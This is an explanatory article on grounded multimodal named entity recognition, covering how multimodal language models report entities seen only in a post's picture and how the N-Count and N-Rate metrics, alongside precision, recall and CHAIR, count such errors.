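# How multimodal language models report entities seen only in the image, and how these errors are counted

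## Extracting named entities from a post and its picture

Named entity recognition is the task of finding the names in a text and sorting them by type, such as person, organisation or place. Social media posts often include a picture, and researchers now give both the text and the picture to a multimodal language model, which takes text and images as input and writes text. Such a model sometimes lists a name that is not in the text. *Beyond Unimodal Shortcuts* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a post with the sentence "Louis Van Gaal forgets who has won a Premier League in his squad". The model listed Manchester United as well as the two names in the sentence, Louis Van Gaal and Premier League. Ma and colleagues attribute the addition to the picture. They call this kind of error visual bias and count it with two figures, N-Count and N-Rate.

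A model with some knowledge of football could name the club in this example from the sentence alone, because Van Gaal was managing Manchester United at the time. Off The Ball's *Louis Van Gaal forgets who has won Premier Leagues in his squad* reports this under almost the same headline.

### The task and the data

Multimodal named entity recognition (MNER) started from the observation that posts are short and pictures might fill in missing context. In *Multimodal Named Entity Recognition for Short Social Media Posts*, Moon, Neves and Carvalho (2018) collected captioned Snapchat images, had the names in the captions annotated, and built a system that weighed the picture against the words for each post. An MNER system returns each entity paired with its type.

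Yu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Grounded Multimodal Named Entity Recognition on Social Media*, added a third element, the place of the entity in the picture, and so defined grounded multimodal named entity recognition (GMNER). Their example is a post about Michael Jordan giving a lecture at the Fields Institute in Toronto. The correct output is three triples:

- (Michael Jordan, person, a box around the man)
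- (the Fields Institute, organisation, a box around the institute)
- (Toronto, location, None)

A box consists of the coordinates of its top-left and bottom-right corners, and "None" means that the entity does not appear in the picture. The four entity types are person, location, organisation and miscellaneous. Here, the box shows that this Michael Jordan is the Berkeley professor, not the basketball player.

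In this task, every entity must come from the post's text, and the picture can only help determine the entity's type and its location in the image. In one of Yu and colleagues' test posts, Loki is happy that a food company now ships to Baltimore and wishes he could eat the food. Going by the text alone, Loki is probably a person, but the picture shows a dog, so the correct type is miscellaneous and the correct box is the one around the dog. A picture can also lead to the wrong type. In one of Ma and colleagues' cases, a model misclassified Rory Calhoun, a person, apparently because the picture contained a cat.

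The standard dataset is Twitter-GMNER. Yu and colleagues built it from two older collections of tweets in which annotators had already marked the entities and their types. They removed tweets without an image and tweets with more than three entities of one type. Three graduate students then independently drew boxes around the entities in the images, and the team discarded tweets whose boxes differed too much between annotators. That left 10,159 tweets, from which the team randomly sampled 10,000.

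| Split | Posts | Entities | Entities with a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 7,000 | 11,782 | 4,694 |
| Validation | 1,500 | 2,453 | 986 |
| Test | 1,500 | 2,543 | 1,036 |

The test set has 2,543 gold (annotator-labeled) entities, or about 1.7 per post, and the correct location for 1,507 of them is None. Most of the people appear in the pictures, but most of the places don't. In 44.2% of all posts, the picture shows none of the entities in the text.

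Those pictures may well still show something that has a name. Yu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of their work that many image regions may contain real-world entities that the text doesn't mention and nobody annotated. The gold labels therefore list the names that belong in the answer, but not the other names a model could have picked up from the picture.

### Precision, recall and F1

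Three figures measure how well a system does. Precision is the number of correct entities divided by the number of entities that the system reported. Recall is the number of correct entities divided by the number of gold entities. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the gold answer for the Van Gaal sentence contains the two names in the sentence, a model that reports both with the right types, but also reports Manchester United, has a precision of 2/3 because two of its three reported entities are correct. Its recall is 1 because it found both gold entities, and its F1 is 0.8.

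An entity counts as correct only if it matches the gold wording exactly, so "Van Gaal" in place of "Louis Van Gaal" is marked wrong. In GMNER the type and the location must be right as well. A predicted box is right if the area it shares with a gold box is more than half of the total area that the two cover together. If the entity is not in the picture, the only right location is None. If the model in the example also drew its box for Van Gaal around the wrong man, that whole triple would be wrong. Only one of its three triples would then be correct, and precision would fall to 1/3, recall to 1/2 and F1 to 0.4.

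Precision and recall have the same numerator, so recall divided by precision gives the number of reported entities relative to the number of gold ones. In the first version of the example, that is 1 ÷ (2/3) = 1.5, or three reported entities for two gold ones. F1 does not depend on where a superfluous entry came from. If the model had added the word "squad" from the sentence as an organisation, instead of Manchester United, F1 would also have been 0.8. Ma and colleagues needed a separate count because a low F1 does not show how many reported names were missing from the sentence.

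### Why older systems could not make this error

Most MNER systems before multimodal language models were taggers, which give each word of a sentence one label. In "Forget Justin Trudeau, it's oil that's driving this loonie rally", the right labels are "beginning of a person" for Justin, "inside a person" for Trudeau and "no entity" for everything else. The system mixes numbers representing the picture into its representation of the words, but it still outputs one label per word.

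In *Can images help recognize entities?*, Chen, Aguilar and colleagues (2021) ran such a tagger on the Trudeau post and its picture, which was not directly related to Trudeau. The tagger labelled the name as miscellaneous instead of person. A misleading picture can make a tagger mislabel a name, miss it, or perhaps tag an ordinary word as an entity, but it cannot make the tagger add a name that the sentence does not contain.

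At the time, researchers worried instead that pictures hardly helped. Chen and colleagues compared taggers with and without images on two Twitter datasets. On the 2017 data, a text-only tagger built on the language encoder BERT reached an F1 of 85.4. Three methods of adding whole-image features gave scores between 85.3 and 86.4, and adding a machine-written caption gave 86.8. On the 2015 data, the text-only tagger scored 71.5, and the versions with image features scored between 69.8 and 71.7.

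Pictures did help in some cases. The text-only tagger did much worse than the multimodal ones on sentences of at most seven words. One image method raised F1 from 63.3 to 71.6 on names that were labeled with more than one type in the training data. On longer sentences, pictures helped less and could even hurt. Bad captions were part of the problem. For a tweet about two basketball teams, the captioning system described a crowd watching tennis, and the tagger got the names wrong. It got them right when given a handwritten caption about basketball.

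Chen and colleagues gave two explanations for the small gains. Pictures on Twitter often have little to do with the names in the text, and the image features then in use were too general. Those features came from networks trained to recognise kinds of object, whereas a name refers to one particular thing. A feature that indicates "person" or "ball" may help a model choose between two entity types, but it does not identify Manchester United. Current models can identify particular people and things from a picture. When Ma and colleagues gave a model only the picture from another of their examples, it correctly identified the basketball player Kevin Durant.

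The other change is in the output. Adding text to the input does not by itself let a tagger output names that are missing from the sentence. In *LLMs as Bridges*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) had a large language model write background notes on each post, partly from a caption of the picture, and appended the notes to the sentence. The notes can contain any name, but the system labels only the words of the original sentence, so a name found only in the notes can affect those labels but cannot be extracted as an entity.

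Even a system that generates its answer step by step can be restricted to words from the sentence. H-Index, which Yu and colleagues built for GMNER, writes its answer as a sequence of numbers. The numbers 1 and 2 mean that the entity is or is not in the picture, 3 to 6 stand for the four entity types, and each number from 7 upwards stands for a word of the sentence. For the lecture post, H-Index writes 7, 8, 1, 3, which means that the first two words name a person who is in the picture. Since no number stands for a word outside the sentence, H-Index cannot output one.

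A multimodal language model that writes its answer as ordinary text has no such limit. It can produce any string, including names that are in neither the sentence nor the picture. Ma and colleagues use such models for the whole GMNER task, as do Zhang, Ning and colleagues in *E2E-GMNER*. Earlier systems often split the work into stages, first the names and then the boxes, so a mistake in the first stage carried over into the second. A single model that does everything avoids this problem, but its output is not restricted to the words of the post.

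### How the picture enters the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. A picture must also be converted into vectors before the model can use it.

The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the three parts that Qwen2.5-VL, one of the model families that Ma and colleagues tested, has for this. A vision encoder cuts the picture into patches 14 pixels wide and computes a vector for each. A small network, the merger, then compresses the vectors of every four neighbouring patches into one vector of the size that the language model uses. The third part is the language model. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the image vectors go into its context "like the embedding of any other token". The successor family, Qwen3-VL, has the same three parts (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

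*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 patches, 4,096 in all. Averaging neighbouring patches reduces the grid to 16 by 16, so the picture takes up 256 tokens in the prompt. The sentence of a tweet takes up far fewer.

The model then handles a single sequence of tokens from the picture and the text. It writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token can depend on everything before it, including the picture. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) states that such a model generates only text tokens and that training does not require it to predict the image tokens.

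Nothing in this design limits the model to names found in the sentence. If the model has no special training for the task, only the wording of the instruction sets that limit. Ma and colleagues instructed the model to "identify all entities in the given text".

### Prompting and training

The later results compare several ways to get a model to do the task. Direct prompting gives the model only a short instruction. Chain-of-thought prompting asks it to write out its reasoning before the answer. Few-shot prompting adds some solved examples to the prompt, three in Ma and colleagues' experiments. These prompting methods leave the model unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains it further on posts with gold answers, adjusting its parameters to make those answers more likely.

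The choice makes an enormous difference to the scores. Ma and colleagues report these percentages for the smaller of their two Qwen2.5-VL models, with 7 billion parameters, on the entities and types of the Twitter-GMNER test set:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 9.8 | 25.3 | 14.1 |
| Chain of thought | 20.2 | 24.0 | 21.9 |
| Chain of thought and three examples | 27.5 | 56.2 | 37.0 |
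| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.0 | 81.3 | 82.2 |

The 72-billion-parameter version scores higher with direct prompting, at an F1 of 41.9, and reaches 57.6 with reasoning and three examples. A text-only BERT tagger scored 77.9 in Yu and colleagues' tests. These Qwen models date from early 2025, so their scores don't indicate what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

The scoring demands the annotators' exact wording and types, so a model that has seen no examples from the dataset has to guess its conventions, such as whether "the" belongs to "the Fields Institute". The prompted models' low scores therefore don't show that they cannot recognise names. Three examples more than doubled the smaller model's recall, probably by showing it what kind of answer the annotators wanted, since so few seem unlikely to have taught it much about names in general. Fine-tuning does the same with 7,000 posts,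 and the gold answer for every post contains only names from the sentence.

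## What an image-only entity is, and when reporting one is an error

An image-only entity is one that a viewer can identify in the picture but that the sentence does not mention. Whether the sentence mentions an entity and whether the picture shows it are separate questions, so there are four possible combinations:

| | Identifiable in the picture | Not identifiable in the picture |
|---|---|---|
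| Mentioned in the sentence | Spurs, in a post with a picture of a Spurs cake box | Premier League, in the same post |
| Not mentioned in the sentence | Manchester United, in the Van Gaal post | University of California, Berkeley, in the post about Michael Jordan's lecture |

Ma and colleagues use the Spurs post as a sample of their training data. The cake box in the picture has the football club's name and logo on it, but nothing in the picture shows the Premier League. The Berkeley entry is hypothetical. A model might add the university because it has learned that Jordan teaches there, although the university is neither named in the sentence nor shown in the picture.

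The correct GMNER answer for a post contains the entities in the top row and none from the bottom row. In one of their longer prompts, Ma and colleagues forbid extracting entities "that appear only in the image but not in the text". They also forbid leaving out an entity because the picture does not show it.

Human annotators for *M3D* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) followed a similar rule. They marked people, places and organisations in video frames only if the subtitles mentioned them. In one frame showing three people, annotators drew a box around only Sylvester Stallone because the subtitle mentions only him.

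"Identifiable" has to mean identifiable to someone with the relevant knowledge. For example, a football fan can recognise a Manchester United badge that another viewer may not. A model can get the club's name from the badge only if it recognises the badge, so models that are better at recognition have more opportunities to report image-only entities.

### Object hallucination and CHAIR

Before image-only entities got any attention, researchers studied a different error in which a model describes something that the picture does not show. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, give the example of a system that captioned a photo "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench". There was no bench. They called this object hallucination and introduced a metric for it, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which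 has two versions:

CHAIRi = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with a hallucinated object / all captions

The caption mentions three objects (the woman, the phone and the bench), and one of them is not in the image, so its CHAIRi is 1/3. CHAIRs is the share of captions with at least one such error, so it is 1 for this caption alone. For the systems that Rohrbach and colleagues tested on a standard set of photos, CHAIRs ranged from 7.4% to 17.7%.

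Computing CHAIR requires knowing which objects are in each picture. Rohrbach and colleagues restricted the check to 80 kinds of object that annotators had already outlined in the photos. A list of synonyms maps the words of a caption to these kinds, so that "player" counts as a person, and a special rule keeps "hot dog" from counting as a dog. They combined the outlined objects with those named in captions that people had written for the same photos. With either source alone, CHAIR counted too many hallucinations, because annotators had outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, and people rarely mention everything in a scene when they write captions.

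The metric is still in use. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) asks models to describe each image in detail and scores the descriptions with the same two fractions.

The name of an image-only entity can describe the picture correctly and still be wrong in a GMNER answer, because the output has to agree with the sentence. CHAIR instead compares the output with the picture. Manchester United would pass a CHAIR-style check on names, since the club can be identified in the picture. In the Spurs post, the same check would count Premier League as hallucinated, although it belongs in the answer.

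The typical cause may also be reversed. One of the captions that Rohrbach and colleagues examined mentions a fork next to a plate of broccoli. A model given only the image did not predict a fork, but a model given only the preceding words did. In their tests, the systems that hallucinated more also tended to make errors like the words-only model's, which come from words that usually go together. With an image-only entity, the name comes from the picture, and the words give no reason, or not enough reason, to expect it.

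### Whether to call it a hallucination

Ma and colleagues mostly write about visual bias, but they also say models are prone to "hallucinate image-only entities as text mentions". Whether "hallucinate" is the right word depends on how one interprets the output.

The argument for calling this a hallucination is that the instruction asked for the entities in the text. By listing Manchester United, the model implies that the text mentions the club, which is false even though the club is in the picture. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) discuss a similar case in *HalluLens*. A document states that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars, a user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. Bang and colleagues classify the answer as factual but hallucinated, because it contradicts the source the user asked about. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination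 Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports a related view, that an answer is hallucinated if it does not match "the evidence the model was supposed to use". For the names in GMNER, that evidence is the sentence.

There is also a precedent from models that take both video and sound. In *AVHBench*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2024) ask some questions about whether a visible but silent object is making a sound. They call a wrong "yes" a video-driven audio hallucination. The object is real, as Manchester United is, but the model assigns it to the wrong input. The parallel is imperfect because a model that answers "yes" makes an explicit claim about the sound, whereas a model that lists a name only implies a claim about the sentence.

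One can object, however, that the model invented nothing. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the visual content, and Manchester United is consistent with it. The comparison with human hallucination also fails. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) cites the psychological concept of a perception without an external stimulus, and here the picture was the stimulus. On this view, the model correctly identified what was in the picture but did the wrong task, listing the entities in the post instead of those in the sentence.

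Newer definitions are often wide enough to include the error. *HalluScope* (2026) counts inconsistency with the textual context as well as with the visual input. *HAD* (2025) treats failure to follow the instruction as a type of hallucination, so the error clearly counts under its definition. But this broader definition makes the term "hallucination" less informative, because a model that misread the sentence and a model that ignored the instruction probably need different remedies.

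Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, keep those two apart. Under their definition, an evaluation has to specify three things:

- a reference world, which settles what is true
- a view, meaning the part of that world that the model can see
- a policy for what to do when sources conflict

An output is a hallucination if it contains at least one claim that is false under these choices. If the reference world is the sentence and the claim is "the sentence mentions Manchester United", the claim is false and the output is a hallucination. If the reference world is the whole post and the claim is "Manchester United appears in this post", the claim is true. Liu and colleagues leave it to whoever designs the evaluation to decide which claims an output contains, so their definition allows either reading.

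In their discussion of AI agents, Liu and colleagues reserve "hallucination" for incorrect beliefs about the environment. An agent that has correct beliefs but ignores the goal has made an instruction-following error. By this distinction, the model hallucinated on the Van Gaal post if it treated the club as part of the sentence, but made an instruction-following error if it identified the club as coming from the picture and listed it anyway. The list alone doesn't show which error occurred, because it is the same in both cases.

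A model that reasons in writing before it gives its list may produce a sentence such as "The text mentions Manchester United". This is an explicit false claim about the text, so "hallucination" is a reasonable word for it. If there is no written reasoning, one could ask the model afterwards whether the name is in the text. *VOPE* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used follow-up questions of this kind to test whether models treated the objects they had written about as present in a picture.

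Answers to such follow-up questions are imperfect evidence. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL wrote a story that mentioned books on a windowsill. The picture did contain books, but when asked afterwards, the model answered that none were visible. In the story-writing task, 35.8% of the objects that this model mentioned and then reported absent were in the picture. Finding a name in a short sentence is presumably easier than finding an object in a photo, so a follow-up question about the sentence may work better. Even so, a correct answer would not prove that the model had kept the two sources separate when it wrote the list.

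### Tasks that want more than the sentence

Long and colleagues needed the follow-up question because CHAIR gives misleading results when a model is supposed to go beyond the picture. They had models infer what might have happened just before a photo was taken, and one answer mentioned a toy that the photo does not show. CHAIR counts the toy as a hallucination. Long and colleagues do not count it as an error, because the task called for imagining things outside the photo and the model, when asked, correctly replied that there was no toy in the image.

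How much this matters depends on the task. GPT-4o later labelled 5.4% of the objects in its picture descriptions as absent from the image, compared with 33.0% of those in its stories about pictures. CHAIR's results were therefore close to those of Long and colleagues' own measure for descriptions, but for stories CHAIR greatly overstated the errors of GPT-4o and some other capable models.

Something similar is true of image-only entities, as other systems extract them on purpose. Tang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Through Change*, built a memory for AI agents that browse websites and talk to users over many sessions. A user may later ask about a backpack that was visible on a shopping page but that nobody mentioned, so the memory has to store it. For each round of conversation, a model extracts the entities and gives each one of three labels:

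- "visual" for anything it can see in the image, which is the default
- "multimodal" if the entity is in the image and the dialogue also names it
- "text" if the dialogue names it but the image does not show it

These labels correspond to three of the four cells in the table above. In the Spurs post, Spurs would be multimodal and Premier League would be text. In the Van Gaal post, Manchester United would be visual, and leaving it out would be the error. The fourth cell has no label because Tang and colleagues instruct the model never to invent an entity that is neither written nor visible. Their definition of "entity" is broader than GMNER's, since it includes things without a name of their own, such as a red delivery truck.

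*MMGraphRAG* (Wan and Yu, 2025) also keeps entities that appear only in the image. The system turns documents into a network of linked entities, which a language model uses to answer questions. If an entity from an image has no counterpart in the text, the system adds details from the text to that entity. In the paper's example, the text reports a hurricane in Florida and the image shows a flooded neighbourhood. The system records the neighbourhood as one in Florida that Hurricane Ian flooded.

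The same name from the same picture can be a mistake in GMNER and a required part of the answer in another system. A system with source labels can still confuse its inputs, but the labels make the confusion easier to see. If a model labelled Manchester United as multimodal, that label would explicitly indicate that the club's name appears in the dialogue.

### Hard cases

Real posts don't always make it clear whether the sentence mentions an entity or whether the picture shows it.

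Suppose a player in the picture wears a shirt with "Rooney" printed on the back, and the sentence does not name him. Rooney is an image-only entity, even though the model read his name as text. An instruction to identify the entities "in the given text" is slightly ambiguous, since the letters on a shirt are text too. Ma and colleagues remove the ambiguity by explicitly excluding entities that appear only in the image.

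A model might also recognise a club's logo and report the league in which the club plays. In the Spurs post, the correct location of Premier League is None, although the picture shows the logo of a Premier League club, so by that standard a club's logo does not show its league. If the sentence had not mentioned the Premier League, the league would belong in the same cell as Berkeley, with the entities that are in neither input, even though the picture would have prompted the error.

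The same happens with a misidentified face. Ma and colleagues report that their trained model had learned about Lady Gaga but was misled by visual cues that resembled her. If a model mistakes a stranger in a picture for Lady Gaga and lists her when the sentence does not mention her, she is not an image-only entity, because she is not in the image. But the model would have got her name from the picture. So "image-only" describes where an entity can be found, while "visual bias" is a claim about what caused the output. The two usually occur together, but not in the cases of the league and the face.

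If the input sentence contains "Spurs" and the model writes "Tottenham Hotspur", the entity is not image-only, because the sentence mentions it under another name. GMNER's exact-match scoring still marks the answer wrong, and a simple search of the sentence for the reported name would not find it. The longer name is not always a sign that the model strayed from the text, since San Antonio's basketball team is also called the Spurs and the picture may legitimately help the model work out which team is meant. Rohrbach and colleagues could handle alternative words with a list of synonyms because they had only 80 kinds of object, but nobody can write a complete list of nicknames for every person and club.

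A hashtag is part of the post's text, so if the Van Gaal post had ended in "#ManchesterUnited", the club would count as mentioned. The case is less clear when a tag contains the name in a longer string, such as "#ManUnitedFamily", because annotators might not mark it as an entity. A model that then reported Manchester United would be wrong according to the gold labels, but not because it had taken the name from the picture.

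The sentence can also refer to something without naming it. The Van Gaal sentence mentions "his squad", meaning Manchester United's. Liu and colleagues have annotators mark descriptions such as "his wife" as well as names, so under their rules "his squad" might count as an entity, and the correct answer would be those two words. Writing "Manchester United" instead is an error in named entity recognition, because a reader can get that name only from the picture or from prior knowledge.

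### Textual bias and wrong types

Ma and colleagues also describe the opposite error, which they call textual bias, where a model attaches an entity from the sentence to a part of the picture that does not show that entity. In their main example, the sentence mentions someone called Iggy, and the picture shows the basketball player Kevin Durant. Iggy is not in the picture, so the correct location is None, but the model drew a box around Durant and labelled it Iggy. It had identified Durant correctly from the picture alone, so inability to recognise him does not explain the mistake.

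Ma and colleagues give two further cases. One model matched the name NFL, the American football league, to the logo of the NBA, the basketball league. Another matched the name Donald Trump to an elderly man who was not Trump. In a separate example, a logo led to the other kind of error when a model listed the NBA as an entity, though it appeared only in the picture.

Both errors treat an entity as though it belonged in the top left cell of the table, where the sentence mentions it and the picture shows it. Iggy belongs in the top right cell because only the sentence mentions him, and Manchester United belongs in the bottom left because only the picture shows it. Kim and colleagues test for a similar pair of errors with sound and video. They ask whether a silent object is making a sound, and whether an object that is audible but out of view is visible.

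A picture can also cause an error without adding a name to the answer. One post names Rory Calhoun in its text, so he belongs in the list, but the model gave him the wrong type. Ma and colleagues attribute the error to the cat in the picture and count it as visual bias. N-Count would not count this error, because the reported name is in the text.

This error is harder to define than the addition of a name. In the post about Loki and the food company, the picture of a dog correctly changes the type from person to miscellaneous. With Rory Calhoun, a picture of a cat seems to have led the model to make a similar change incorrectly. One of Ma and colleagues' instructions is to choose the type mainly from the text and to consider the picture when the text is not enough. A model therefore has to judge whether the text is enough and whether the animal in the picture is the one named. It can exclude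 Manchester United from the list using the sentence alone.

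## Counting reported entities that are absent from the sentence

The gold labels are enough to score textual bias because they record which entities are missing from the picture. They do not list what else the picture shows, so to score visual bias directly, someone would have to look at the picture for each extra name and identify who or what is in it. Ma and colleagues considered it impractical to inspect every test image, so they introduced "two indirect metrics", N-Count and N-Rate, which require only the sentence and the model's output.

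### The procedure

The calculation has four steps:

1. Give the model every post in the test set and collect the entities that it reports.
2. Compare the name of each reported entity with the sentence of the same post.
3. Count the names that are absent from their sentence. The result is N-Count.
4. Divide N-Count by the number of all reported entities. The result is N-Rate.

For the Van Gaal post, the model reported three entities. Only Manchester United is absent from the sentence, so N-Count is 1 and N-Rate is 1/3.

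The procedure ignores types, locations, and whether a word in the sentence really is a name. If the model had added "squad" as a fourth entity, N-Count would still be 1, because the word is in the sentence. This second mistake would improve N-Rate, lowering it from 1/3 to 1/4, because the extra entry makes the denominator larger.

According to Ma and colleagues, lower values of N-Count and N-Rate indicate weaker visual bias. Low values are a good sign only if recall and precision are also reasonably high, because a model that reports nothing has an N-Count of 0, and a model that lists every word of the sentence as an entity has an N-Rate of 0.

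Ma and colleagues also measure textual bias with N-Precision and N-Recall, which are precision and recall for the entities whose location is None.

### The published formulas

The appendix of the preprint gives the two measures as formulas for a sentence s in which the model reports k entities, e₁ to eₖ:

N-Count = (1/k) × Σ 1{eᵢ ∉ s}

N-Rate = N-Count / k

The symbol ∉ means "is not in". The indicator function 1{...} equals 1 if the condition in the braces is true and 0 if it is false. Adding its values for all k entities gives the number of absent names.

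The formulas contain a slip, because N-Count should be this sum alone. With the factor 1/k in front, the first formula already gives the rate, and the second divides by k again. For the Van Gaal post, the sum is 1 and k is 3, so the printed formulas give an N-Count of 1/3 and an N-Rate of 1/9. The correct versions are:

N-Count = Σ 1{eᵢ ∉ s}

N-Rate = N-Count / k

The explanation of the indicator mistakenly reverses the condition in the formula. It defines the indicator as 1 if the entity is mentioned in the sentence and 0 otherwise, but the formula counts entities that are absent from the sentence. If the explanation were right, N-Count would be the number of names the model correctly took from the text, and a low value would be bad.

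Neither slip affects the published results, which follow the definition in words. The highest N-Count is 1,372, but the printed formula can never give a value above 1. The lowest is 3, for a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that found 82.9% of the 2,543 gold entities. Those roughly 2,100 names all appear in their sentences, so the 3 cannot be the number of names that are present.

### Combining posts

The formulas cover a single sentence, and there is more than one way to get from there to a figure for the whole test set. Suppose a model reports four entities for post A, of which two are absent from the sentence, and one entity for post B, which is present:

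| | Reported | Absent | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Post B | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Both posts, pooled | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| Both posts, averaged | | | 25% |

Pooling adds up the names from all posts before dividing, so posts with many reported names have more influence. Averaging the per-post rates gives each post the same weight, but it needs an extra rule for posts where the model reports nothing, since their rate would be zero divided by zero. N-Rate is defined in words as a proportion of all reported entities, which matches the pooled version.

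An error rate can depend heavily on whether repeated items are counted once or every time they appear. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) had models label phrases in hospital discharge summaries with codes from a standard medical vocabulary, and looked for codes that do not exist. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the whole task by itself, 18.84% of the codes it wrote were invented. The figure was 55.04% when each distinct code was counted once, because real codes recurred more often than invented ones.

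N-Rate has the same form as the caption metric CHAIRi, but Ma and colleagues don't define an equivalent of CHAIRs, which would be the share of posts with at least one absent name. In the example above, that share would be 50%, since one of the two posts contains an absent name. An N-Count of 241 means that at most 241 of the 1,500 test posts (16%) contain an absent name. The number could be much lower if a few posts account for many of the names.

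### When a name counts as present

Step 2 of the procedure needs a rule for deciding whether a name is in the sentence, and Ma and colleagues do not specify one. The strictest rule would require exactly the same characters. If the sentence had "Louis Van Gaal" and the model wrote "Louis van Gaal", the name would then count as absent.

Punctuation could cause the same problem. One sentence in the dataset contains "Kevin Durant 's emotional MVP speech", with a space before the apostrophe. If the dataset treats other names this way, McDonald's would appear as "McDonald 's", and a model that wrote the name normally would add 1 to N-Count.

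Other researchers have used more lenient rules. In *SEER*, Sampath, Aran and Mower Provost (2025) asked language models to copy the phrases that express emotion from a transcript. They then calculated the fraction of the phrases the models returned that were not in the transcript, which is essentially N-Rate for a task without pictures. They converted all text to lower case and removed punctuation before comparing. Born and colleagues also ignored capitalization when they searched the hospital notes for the phrases a model had extracted.

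A rule can also be too lenient. A program that ignores capitals and accepts any matching run of letters will find "US" inside "because", so it should match only whole words.

Names that share a word are harder to count. If a sentence mentions "Barack and Michelle Obama" and the model reports "Barack Obama", both words are in the sentence, but not next to each other. A search for the whole name would count it as absent, while a search for the separate words would count it as present. Even H-Index, the system that can only point to words in the sentence, could produce this name, because when Yu and colleagues convert its output back into entities, they require the words to be in ascending order of position but not adjacent.

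A stricter rule raises every N-Count, but probably not equally for all methods. Solved examples and training show a model how closely to copy the wording of the sentence, so under a strict rule, some of the decrease in N-Count that follows their use could come from more exact copying.

### Results

Ma and colleagues give both figures for four models they tested: the two Qwen2.5-VL models, GLM-4.5V from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and MimoVL-7B from Xiaomi. They trained the two smallest with their own method, Modality-aware Consistency Reasoning (MCR).

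| Model | Method | N-Rate | N-Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Direct prompting | 29.2% | 1,372 |
| | Chain of thought | 15.6% | 610 |
| | Chain of thought and three examples | 5.8% | 241 |
| GLM-4.5V | Direct prompting | 26.9% | 898 |
| | Chain of thought | 24.3% | 820 |
| | Chain of thought and three examples | 13.8% | 464 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Chain of thought and three examples | 13.2% | 363 |
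| | MCR | 0.1% | 3 |
| MimoVL-7B | Chain of thought and three examples | 24.3% | 637 |
| | MCR | 0.2% | 5 |

With direct prompting, more than a quarter of the names that the two larger models reported were not in the sentence. Qwen2.5-VL-72B reported almost one absent name per post. GLM-4.5V's rate was only slightly lower, but it reported a third fewer absent names because it reported far fewer names in total.

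Written reasoning and examples together reduced Qwen2.5-VL-72B's rate to a fifth of its original value and GLM-4.5V's to about half. Reasoning alone nearly halved Qwen2.5-VL-72B's rate but lowered GLM-4.5V's by only 2.6 percentage points.

After training with MCR, absent names almost disappeared. Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced 3, or one for every 500 posts, and MimoVL-7B produced 5, or one for every 300. This difference is too small to rank the two models. Both still found more than 82% of the gold entities, so they did not get these low counts by reporting few entities.

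For the smaller models, the table has no figures for direct prompting, chain of thought without examples, or ordinary supervised fine-tuning. At these sizes, it therefore compares MCR only with a model that has had no training for the task.

### Absent names and precision

Because the gold entities come from the text and scoring requires their exact wording, a name that is absent from the sentence is always wrong. This gives a limit on N-Rate, because the correct names and the absent names are separate groups within the reported ones:

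correct + absent ≤ reported

Dividing by the number of reported entities turns the first term into precision and the second into N-Rate:

precision + N-Rate ≤ 1

N-Rate ≤ 1 − precision

The precision here is the one for MNER. Precision for GMNER would also work, but it is lower, so the limit would be looser.

Where Ma and colleagues did not report N-Rate, precision still sets an upper limit on it. After supervised fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a precision of 83.0% and MimoVL-7B 81.7%, so their N-Rates were at most 17.0% and 18.3%, and may have been far lower. H-Index had a precision of 79.4% in the same comparison, which allows an N-Rate of up to 20.6%, but it has almost no way to report an absent name. With direct prompting, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a precision of 9.8%, and the resulting limit of 90.2% is too high to be useful.

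Where both the share of reported entities that were wrong and the share that were absent from the sentence are available, dividing the second by the first gives the proportion of errors that were absent names. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B with direct prompting, 67.8% of the reported entities were wrong. Absent names made up 29.2% of all reported entities, or 43% of the wrong ones.

| Model | Method | Wrong, as a share of all reported | Absent, as a share of all reported | Absent, as a share of the wrong ones |
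|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Direct prompting | 67.8% | 29.2% | 43% |
| | Chain of thought | 59.5% | 15.6% | 26% |
| | Chain of thought and three examples | 53.0% | 5.8% | 11% |
| GLM-4.5V | Direct prompting | 57.0% | 26.9% | 47% |
| | Chain of thought | 46.3% | 24.3% | 52% |
| | Chain of thought and three examples | 46.9% | 13.8% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MCR | 17.4% | 0.1% | 1% |
| MimoVL-7B | MCR | 17.8% | 0.2% | 1% |

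The names in the remaining wrong outputs do appear in the sentence. For some, the model must have chosen the wrong type or boundaries. Others are words that the annotators did not mark as entities.

Approximate numbers for Qwen2.5-VL-72B show how the two groups of errors changed. Recall times 2,543 gives the number of correct entities, and dividing that by precision gives the number reported:

| Method | Reported | Correct | Absent | Other errors |
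|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 4,723 | 1,521 | 1,372 | 1,830 |
| Chain of thought | 3,786 | 1,533 | 610 | 1,643 |
| Chain of thought and three examples | 4,026 | 1,892 | 241 | 1,893 |

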